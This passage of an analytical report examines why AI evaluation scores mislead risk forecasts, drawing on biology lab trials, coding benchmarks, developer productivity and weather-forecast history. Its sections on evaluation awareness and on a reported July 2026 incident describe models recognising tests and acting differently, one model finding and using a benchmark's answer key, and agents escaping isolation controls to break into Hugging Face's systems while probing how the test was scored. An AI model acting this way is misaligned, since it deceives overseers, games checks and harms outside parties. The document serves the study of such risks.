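In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Chance could explain the difference between 12% and the observed 6.6%. It is very unlikely to explain the result with models, because a true rate of 27% would have meant about 21 completions among the 77 people in that group, and there were only 4. SaferAI's risk models depend on similar expert judgements, which are rarely checked this directly.

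Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, in an analysis they devised afterwards. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A benefit, possibly a substantial one, is therefore more likely than not, but a slight hindrance is also possible. The gains don't simply multiply across stages. Applying the factor at each of three stages would give $1.42^3\approx2.9$, but the same statistical model puts the effect on completing the three core tasks at only 1.32.

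#### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains little of the gap, since both studies used models of about the same generation. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory models ran without safety classifiers, which should have made them more helpful.

A more likely explanation is that the model could do more of the computer-based task by itself. It can supply the whole answer for a participant to pass on, but in a laboratory a person still has to do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

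The endpoints also treat partial success differently. Accuracy averages many separate questions, while someone who completes two of the three core tasks counts as a failure on the laboratory endpoint. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of people with models reached 21 of them. With partial progress as the main measure, the same trial would have produced a more worrying result.

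The models also helped most clearly with cell culture, which was not the main obstacle. In that task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Far fewer people completed the later core tasks, and in one of them the models often recommended the wrong materials. The few who could complete the later tasks may well have been able to do cell culture without a model. If so, the models helped more people pass an early step without increasing the number who finished.

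These results concern models that are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case. As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of newer models appears to be public. Evaluators can't assume that the gap between computer and laboratory results will stay the same. If newer models give reliable advice at the steps where most people failed, many more people could complete the task even if test scores improve only modestly.

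### Code that passes the tests

In software, fewer steps separate the test from real use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. In practice, a developer submits such a change as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

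For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

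After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, and others for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

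Whether a rejection matters depends on the target outcome. Untidy code is a failure if a company wants to know how much maintainers' time an agent will save, but criminals could still use untidy malware if it works. The automated tests may therefore overstate an agent's usefulness to a software project while giving a fairly good indication of its usefulness to an attacker.

A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by subtracting it from every new score, but this would fail if the gap kept changing. METR found that automated test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. But the evidence for this is weak, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

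### Bottlenecks between the proxy and the outcome

Merging a change is only one step toward producing software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several later steps as well. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

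| Measured quantity | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180%, six times the 30% increase in releases, and the increase in lines of code was roughly 50 times that in releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any marketplace. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

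#### How a later step limits the effect

Their explanation is that human work at later steps acts as a bottleneck. In their model, each step combines the output of the step before with new effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. Suppose AI multiplies the earlier output by $A$ while the effort at the next step stays the same. The output of that next step then grows by a factor of

$$G=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

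Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the step depends on the earlier output, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of that output can replace effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which gives $\rho=-3$ and means that extra code is a poor replacement for review. If $\theta$ is 0.5, an invented value, the results are:

| Growth in earlier output | Growth in next step's output |
| --- | --- |
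| 2 times | 1.21 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times |

A second step with the same values would reduce the 26% gain to about 10%, so a proxy's error depends on how many bottlenecks lie between it and the target outcome. The error also grows as the proxy rises. Going from twice as much code to ten times as much would add only about 5 percentage points to the next step's output, even though it looks like dramatic progress.

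For the same reason, it matters which stage of the work a tool improves. A tool that makes releases slightly easier could increase final output more than one that makes writing code ten times faster, but a benchmark of code-writing would rank the second tool higher.

The data fit this account but don't prove it. Demirer and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the shrinking effects, so their value isn't independent evidence for bottlenecks. The rows of the first table also cover different people, because the releases figure includes only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI. Selection could also explain part of the increases. When developers adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, their commits stayed about 23% higher, perhaps partly because people adopt tools when they are starting more work. A bias of that size would hardly change the estimate for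 commits, but a similar bias in releases would account for most of the 30% increase.

SaferAI's formula for yearly harm multiplies its main factors and includes no bottleneck between them, so doubling the number of attempted attacks always doubles the estimated harm. The real increase would be smaller if, for example, criminals could not negotiate with twice as many victims.

#### When the bottleneck moves

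A later step may stop limiting output if people change how they do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, adjusted for company-wide changes, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Because the company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, they regard the effects as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

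Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Human review could have become the kind of bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe, but the company shifted much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%.

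A forecast based on the old rate of human review would have underestimated how much code the company merged. It is less clear whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not rise, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and outages.

Safety forecasts can fail in the same way. A prediction that AI will cause little harm because some human step is slow is reliable only while that step remains necessary and nobody automates it. Evaluators who rely on such a bottleneck should measure it directly, and again when new models appear.

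### When a test understates ability

Scores can also be too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did during tests, and collected examples from other evaluators. They found several reasons why a capable agent may fail:

- The agent lacks a tool it needs, or the tool doesn't work with the test software. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests.
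- The time or computing budget runs out. In cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as their budgets grew by orders of magnitude.
- The model refuses the task, and the test counts the refusal as inability.
- The scoring is wrong. A bug in HCAST, a collection of tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Kirgis and colleagues used as their case study τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on simulated customer service for an airline. One of its scores gives credit only if an agent completes the same task in all five attempts. They conclude that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made this score understate the best agents' ability by nearly 50%. A score this strict can magnify small faults in a test. For example, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time completes all five attempts 77% of the time, if the attempts are independent. If an ambiguous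 instruction lowers its success rate to 85%, the five-attempt score falls to 44%.

Human trials can also understate a model's ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models averaged 42% on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology questions, while the best model alone scored 60.5%. Many participants would have done better by submitting that model's answers unchanged. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image to them. Better-trained users might have gained more, although participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

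Underestimating an agent's abilities is especially dangerous in tests of misuse. If an agent fails to break into a network because the evaluator left out a standard tool, an attacker can add the tool. Reading the logs can reveal this cause of failure, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show.

A test can also underestimate an agent's ability and overestimate the usefulness of its work, so that the two errors cancel. Suppose an agent can write working code for 80% of problems, but a missing tool lowers its test score to 60%. In real use it has the tool, and maintainers accept three-quarters of its working code, or 60% of its attempts. The test score matches this outcome only by coincidence. Adding the tool to the test would raise the score to 80%, which measures the agent's ability better but overestimates the rate of accepted work by 20 percentage points.

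## How the choice of quantity distorts the forecast

An evaluator who sees in the logs that a tool was missing can add it and rerun the test. Errors caused by the choice of quantity are harder to fix, because running the same test more carefully doesn't remove them.

### Counting what is easy to score

Evaluators prefer outcomes that a computer can check, because automatic scoring takes little effort and gives the same result whoever runs it. Measuring only these outcomes leaves out work that needs a person's judgement, such as deciding which experiment to run, so forecasts of usefulness tend to be too high, as do those based on METR's tidy software tasks. The clearest evidence is METR's finding that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed automated tests.

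A partial remedy is to have experts judge a random sample of results and use their verdicts to correct the automatic score. Suppose 60% of an agent's changes pass the tests, and experts accept 50 of the 100 passing changes they review. The corrected forecast is that 30% of all changes will pass and be accepted, with a 95% range of about 24% to 36%. The review takes experts time, and they have to repeat it for new models because the gap between test results and expert verdicts may change.

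### Detecting a dangerous ability too late

Cost also affects which tasks evaluators keep. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates from METR's data that when the human time for a task doubles, the cost of having an AI agent attempt it roughly doubles too. The paper then simulates an evaluator who would ideally use tasks the current model completes between 10% and 90% of the time, but who drops the hardest ones first when money is short. The longest tasks account for most of the cost, so an evaluator with a tenth of the full budget can only afford tasks up to about a tenth of the original maximum length.

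Bova set a danger threshold at a time horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days, and compared how well METR's fitted curve and a weighted score detected that a model had crossed it. The weighted score adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. Unless the budget was nearly complete, this score detected the crossing late or not at all, because a dangerous model could not earn points on the missing tasks. The fitted curve worked well even after large budget cuts, because it can be used to infer a long horizon from success on shorter tasks.

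Bova recommends the fitted curve for this reason. But his simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve the method assumes, an advantage it may not have with real models. He calls the weighted score's lags substantial but doesn't give their length.

An earlier model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, shows what happens when testing stops just above a threshold. It puts danger on a single scale and gives each part of the scale a detection rate $k$. Where $k$ is constant, the chance that nobody has noticed a crossing by the time models are a distance $\Delta$ past the threshold is

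$$e^{-k\Delta}.$$

In the illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance by one unit per step. The published results match $k=2$ for good testing and $k=0.5$ for weak testing.

| Testing | Average lag when detected | Chance of never detecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good throughout | 0.5 steps | Almost zero |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Good up to level 6, then $k=0.1$ | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
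| Weak up to level 6, then $k=0.1$ | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

In the last row, the chance of a miss is $e^{-(0.5\times1+0.1\times4)}\approx0.41$. The average lag in that row is shorter than with weak testing throughout, even though the testing is worse, because the average excludes crossings that nobody detects. An evaluator who tracked only the average lag could conclude that cutting the hardest tests had helped.

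Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current level of ability and tests well above it, which means paying for tests that every current model fails. The interval between tests also delays detection. If evaluators ran a perfect test every six months, they would still detect the crossing of a threshold three months late on average.

### Training towards a published measure

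The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. This observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, is now usually simplified to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In AI, a benchmark becomes a target when developers compete on it.

Suppose a model's score is $S=A+E$, where $A$ is ability that carries over to real work and $E$ is anything that helps only on this test, such as familiarity with its format. If $A$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, a model that scores $s$ points above average has an expected advantage in real ability of

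$$s\,\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 10 for $A$ and 5 for $E$, a 20-point lead on the test predicts a 16-point lead in ability. If some developers train towards the test and the standard deviation of $E$ rises to 10, the same test lead predicts only a 10-point lead in ability. Training towards the test also raises the average $E$, so all models look more capable than they are. On a safety benchmark, the same training makes models look safer than they are, which is more dangerous than overstating their capability.

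OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The company said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI also examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, and a model could score higher only by other means, such as remembering answers.

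Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so the overall error could go either way. Evaluators can avoid leaks by keeping test problems private and replacing them often. However, outsiders can't check private problems for faults, and each replacement interrupts the trend that forecasters want to extend.

#### Does measuring progress speed it up?

Some critics argue that METR's time-horizon chart accelerates the progress it tracks, even if no company trains on METR's tasks. They compare it to Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Gordon Moore, who co-founded a chip company, later called his forecast a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than it predicted. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia presented the growth of agents' time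 horizons as the exponential curve to bet on. If such endorsements attract investment, the chart helps AI companies more than it helps the public prepare.

METR first published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the earlier models that established the trend, but that doesn't rule out an effect on progress since then. Another reply is that models improve with computing power whether or not anyone plots the results, but nobody can observe how fast they would have improved without the chart. The chart also gives governments and forecasters a warning they would otherwise lack. The critics' claim that the chart speeds up progress by attracting investment is plausible, but the evidence consists mostly of investors and commentators citing the chart, which doesn't show that investors would have invested less without it.

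If the critics are right, publishing the trend makes extrapolations of it more accurate, so their accuracy is a poor reason to publish it. METR could concentrate on measures that encourage safer development, such as how easily people can monitor a model, but the public would then have less information about how quickly general capabilities are growing.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluation awareness can cause errors in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has inferred that its actions have no consequences. In a capability test, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web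 research, and then found and used the answer key.

#### How often models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Li and colleagues, made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

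Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 models, and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. But every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use, so these scores partly measure a reaction to writing style rather than the ability to recognise tests. Having another model rewrite the last few messages did not remove this effect.

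Models can also come to recognise tests more often during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. A developer who measured misbehaviour at the start and end of such a run could mistake greater awareness of being tested for better behaviour.

Measured rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on what evaluators examine. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested six open models and found signs of awareness in 0.2% to 6.1% of responses, depending on the model. The models' internal activity distinguished tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in every model, but the internal and written signals barely matched on individual prompts. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's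 full reasoning showed clear awareness 5.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% for summaries of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which a copy of Claude translates Claude's internal activity into words. The translations suggested that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where it never mentioned this suspicion. The figure for real conversations was less than 1%. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong and sometimes include invented details, so these percentages are rough.

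#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a forecast only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, work by OpenAI and Apollo Research found more covert misbehaviour when experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they added such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a newer study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Both results could be right, since whether a model mentions a test may not show whether the test affects its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned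 being tested so often.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between a behaviour's rate in test-like conditions and its rate in realistic ones the *evaluation differential*. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a safety limit of 10%. If its rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, it schemes in 25% of real cases and exceeds the limit. They also prove that an average score can't reveal this gap, because two models with the same average over both conditions can have quite different gaps.

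A simple calculation shows how much recognition such an error would require. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $f$ of test cases, never misbehaves in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If $P_T$ is its misbehaviour rate in the test, its rate in real use is

$$P_D=\frac{P_T}{1-f}.$$

If a model recognises 26% of the cases, the rate Anthropic found on SWE-bench Verified, a measured rate of 5% would correspond to a real rate of 6.8%. For the real rate to be 25%, the model would have to recognise 80% of the cases. These figures hold only if recognition is equally common in every kind of case. If models recognise dramatic, high-stakes scenarios most easily, the error will be largest in those scenarios, which matter most.

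Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, then limiting any safety claim according to how much the results differ. This takes many more runs, and evaluators can't safely run realistic versions of some dangerous tasks. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity so that it acts as though it were in real use. This worked for Hua and colleagues (2025) on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, but it requires access that outside evaluators rarely have.

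### Forecasts that change the outcome

Economists encountered a similar problem when they used past data to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. This argument is called the *Lucas critique*. For example, unemployment may have been lower in past periods of higher inflation, but if a government deliberately raises inflation, workers and employers will come to expect it and the reduction in unemployment may disappear. Similarly, a relationship between benchmark scores and AI incidents may no longer hold once companies start restricting models with high scores.

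*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical treatment of predictions that influence what they predict. A simple case shows that such a forecast may have no correct value. Suppose a model would cause 200 incidents next year, and its developer will add a filter that prevents 90% of them if the forecast is above 100. If $f$ is the published forecast, the number of incidents is

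$$R(f)=\begin{cases}20 & \text{if } f>100,\\ 200 & \text{if } f\le 100.\end{cases}$$

No value of $f$ satisfies $f=R(f)$. A forecast of 200 leads to 20 incidents, and a forecast of 20 leads to 200.

Suppose the evaluators forecast 200 incidents, the developer adds the filter, and 21 incidents occur. The forecast looks almost ten times too high, while a rival who predicted 20 without considering any filter looks nearly perfect. Scoring both forecasts against the outcome would wrongly favor the rival, because the developer would have had about 200 incidents if it had relied on the rival's forecast and not added the filter.

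The remedy is to publish two forecasts, one with the filter and one without it. Only one of these conditions will occur, but the filter's log gives some evidence about the other. If reviewers confirm that the filter stopped 185 genuine attempts, adding the 21 incidents gives 206, close to the original forecast. But the log misses people who gave up before trying, and it may count one persistent person many times.

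A better check is to leave a random 5% of use unfiltered. The developer can then expect to see about ten incidents in that group, nine of which the filter would have prevented. Allowing those nine may be acceptable if the incidents are needless confirmation requests, but not if they are attacks.

The opposite error occurs if a developer withholds models with alarming forecasts. Suppose every model would cause 10 incidents if released, but half are forecast to cause 5 and half to cause 20. If the developer releases only the models forecast to cause fewer than 10, every forecast that anyone can check will be half the actual number. Regulators who consider the historical accuracy of such forecasts, as the EU code suggests, therefore need to know about the models that developers withheld.

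### Outcomes that depend on what gets reported

Choosing a quantity is still a problem when evaluators measure outcomes after release. Automated driving has years of public data on failures, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often use these data to compare companies when the data cannot support the comparison. It is a position paper without new measurements, but the reporting rules it describes are enough to establish the main point.

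California required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stops driving, for example because a human takes over. A company can have fewer disengagements because its cars drive better or because it tests them on easier roads. The state's motor-vehicle department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The US road-safety regulator collects crash reports instead, but some are unverified and several may describe the same crash. The reports also don't account for how far each company's cars drove.

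The expected number of reports is

$$N=M\lambda c,$$

where $M$ is the distance driven, $\lambda$ is the crash rate and $c$ is the share of crashes that get reported. The following figures are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Share reported | 90% | 40% |
| Reported crashes | 18 | 4 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.8 | 2.0 |

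Company A has 4.5 times as many reports, although its cars crash less than half as often per mile. Dividing reports by distance puts the companies in the right order but makes them look almost equal. The rest of the error arises because Company A monitors its cars more carefully and so reports a larger share of its crashes. A raw count can therefore overstate or understate risk, depending on how much a system is used and how closely people monitor it.

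Some cases have better data. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crash rates over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. The study had enough mileage because Waymo was involved, but Waymo also had an interest in the result. Even this distance is short for studying deaths. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the death rate is below one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, or 42 times the distance in the study.

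Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that specifies the capability, the outcome, the amount and conditions of use, how the data are collected, and the basis for comparison before anyone interprets the numbers. For language models, it would require companies to disclose how much each model is used and how many conversations the company checks for misbehaviour. Companies may consider those figures commercially sensitive, and independent auditors would need access to confirm them.

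### Outcomes on nobody's list

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

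OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a forecast made for a public release would not have covered it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size, played a smaller part. Around that model's release, METR reported unusually frequent cheating, and OpenAI reported more unrequested actions than with the previous model. These figures hinted at the problem, but neither measured how often agents in separate tests contact one another or enter another company's systems, so neither could have provided a rate for this kind of incident.

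The test score was no better as a warning. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores, so anyone watching only the scores would have had no sign that the agents had broken into real systems.

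OpenAI could have measured some of the relevant behaviour earlier. When it later reviewed the training records, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. The review used monitoring that OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so it doesn't show that the earlier monitoring would have caught these behaviours.

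An internal team had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In Bova's models, a danger counts as detected once a test registers it, but in this case about eight weeks passed between the first observation and an effective response.

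Independent evidence about those weeks is limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, a forecast for public use might have been accurate even though harm occurred inside the company during a risk evaluation.

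Developers can search for behaviour that isn't on their list, as OpenAI's audit of simulated ChatGPT replies does, and extend the search to training and internal tests. Monitoring agents' reasoning takes a lot of computing power, and staff have to investigate many false alarms. Developers can also estimate how incomplete their list is, using a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is roughly the share of recorded incidents whose kind has appeared only once. If 12 of 200 incidents are the only examples of their kind, that chance is about 6%. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so it would give little warning of what a more capable model might do.

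## What weather and earthquake forecasters chose to predict

Weather forecasters and seismologists had to choose what to measure long before AI evaluators did. In both fields, an ambitious early forecast failed badly, and later forecasters made progress by predicting something else.

### Richardson's pressure forecast

Around 1920, forecasters in London searched an index of old weather maps for days that resembled the current one and assumed that the weather would develop as it had then. Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics instead, much as astronomers calculate the positions of planets. He divided the atmosphere into boxes, described each box with numbers for quantities such as pressure and wind, and used the equations of motion to calculate how fast each number was changing.

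Richardson's worked example used observations from central Europe on 20 May 1910. It gave a change in surface pressure of 145 millibars in six hours, about a hundred times too large. He blamed errors in the wind data.

Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, explains why surface pressure was a bad target for this method. Pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows into a column than flows out. The inflow and outflow are both large and nearly equal, so a small error in either can swamp the difference between them. If a column of width $L$ has surface pressure $p$, and the wind entering it is faster than the wind leaving it by $\Delta u$, the pressure rises at a rate of

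$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{p\,\Delta u}{L}.$$

If air flowed into a column 15 km wide just 1 metre per second faster than it flowed out, the pressure would double in about four hours. The meteorologist Max Margules showed in 1904 that nobody could measure winds precisely enough to forecast pressure this way.

Richardson also assumed that the pressure would keep changing at its initial rate for six hours. A later book chapter, also titled *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, compares this to forecasting the tide from a single wave. If an arriving wave raises the water at 1 metre per second, six hours at that rate would raise the sea by 21.6 km. Modern forecasters avoid the problem by removing spurious fast waves from the starting data and calculating in short steps. The chapter reports that removing these waves from Richardson's own data gives realistic rates of change. Surface pressure was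 therefore predictable in principle, but not with the methods and computing power he had.

### The 500-millibar surface

*Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) presented the first weather forecasts made with an electronic computer. The Princeton research group had considered using the full equations or a simplified three-dimensional model. According to Lynch, the full equations risked repeating Richardson's failure, and the simplified model needed too much computation. The group chose to predict a single variable, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half the pressure at sea level. This height is usually around 5.5 km.

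Few people outside meteorology cared about this height, but a single equation could predict it. The calculation repeats four steps:

1. Work out the wind from the height map, since air at this level flows roughly along lines of equal height.
2. Work out the air's rotation, or *vorticity*, from the wind.
3. Move the vorticity along with the wind.
4. Work out a new height map from the new pattern of vorticity.

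In symbols,

$$\frac{D}{Dt}(\zeta+f)=0,\qquad \zeta\approx\frac{g}{f}\nabla^2 z,$$

where $z$ is the height, $\zeta$ is the vorticity, $f$ is the contribution from the Earth's rotation, $g$ is gravity, and $D/Dt$ is the rate of change following the moving air. Height is the only unknown.

A more complete equation has another term for air spreading out or converging, the quantity that ruined Richardson's forecast. This term is close to zero at one level in the middle of the atmosphere, so choosing a variable at that level let Charney and colleagues leave out the hardest part of the calculation. They estimated that the level was between 500 and 400 millibars, and used 500 because the US Weather Bureau already drew maps for it.

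It also eliminated the fast waves. The full equations would have required time steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 steps for a one-day forecast. With the simpler equation, three-hour steps gave practically the same result as one-hour steps. Even so, the ENIAC, the computer they borrowed from the US Army, took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

They made four forecasts for dates in early 1949. The first, of an intense storm over the United States, was "uniformly poor". The next two got several large features right, and the fourth was hard to check because the main changes happened where there were few observations. Because the model was so simple, its failures were informative. It left out the effects of temperature contrasts. When the team included these in a rough calculation for one storm system the model had missed, the result was closer to what happened.

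Whether the forecasts beat a guess of "no change" depends on how they are scored. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recreated them with a modern reconstruction of the 1949 data. By root-mean-square error, one forecast was worse than no change, one was better and two were about equal, although the article's summary counts three as worse. By the S1 score, which measures errors in the slope of the height map, three were significantly better than no change and one was about equal. The slope determines the wind, so S1 is probably the better measure of whether the forecasts were useful.

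### The wait for rain and temperature

Routine computer forecasts began in the United States in 1955 with a three-level model. The more complex early models performed poorly, so meteorologists went back to a single-level model, which Lynch says gave useful guidance for almost a decade. People who wanted to know whether it would rain still relied on human forecasters, who could use the computed maps as one source among several.

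In 1972, Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US National Weather Service described *model output statistics*, a method for turning a computer model's output into forecasts of local weather such as rain and surface temperature. The method fits an equation linking past model forecasts for a place to the weather observed there. For example, if the temperature in a valley is usually two degrees lower than the model predicts, the equation corrects for this.

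The harm from the delay is hard to estimate because nobody knows how well a direct attempt to forecast rain would have done in 1950. Richardson's failure and the poor results from the three-level model suggest that a more ambitious start would not have produced useful rain forecasts much sooner. A clearer problem is that people can keep using a convenient target after the reason for choosing it is gone. Masi and Balestriero (2025) note in *SAFE* that developers of recent AI weather models still mostly report results for the height of the 500-millibar surface and the temperature at 850 millibars. Rain is a relatively new target for these models, and *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) calls for a fuller evaluation of their rain forecasts.

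### Finley's tornadoes

A badly chosen score can make a useless forecast look good. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur in a given district.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time. But as the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out the same year, always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado" and dividing the number of correct tornado forecasts by the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred. By this measure, Finley scores $28/123$, or 23%, and always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero.

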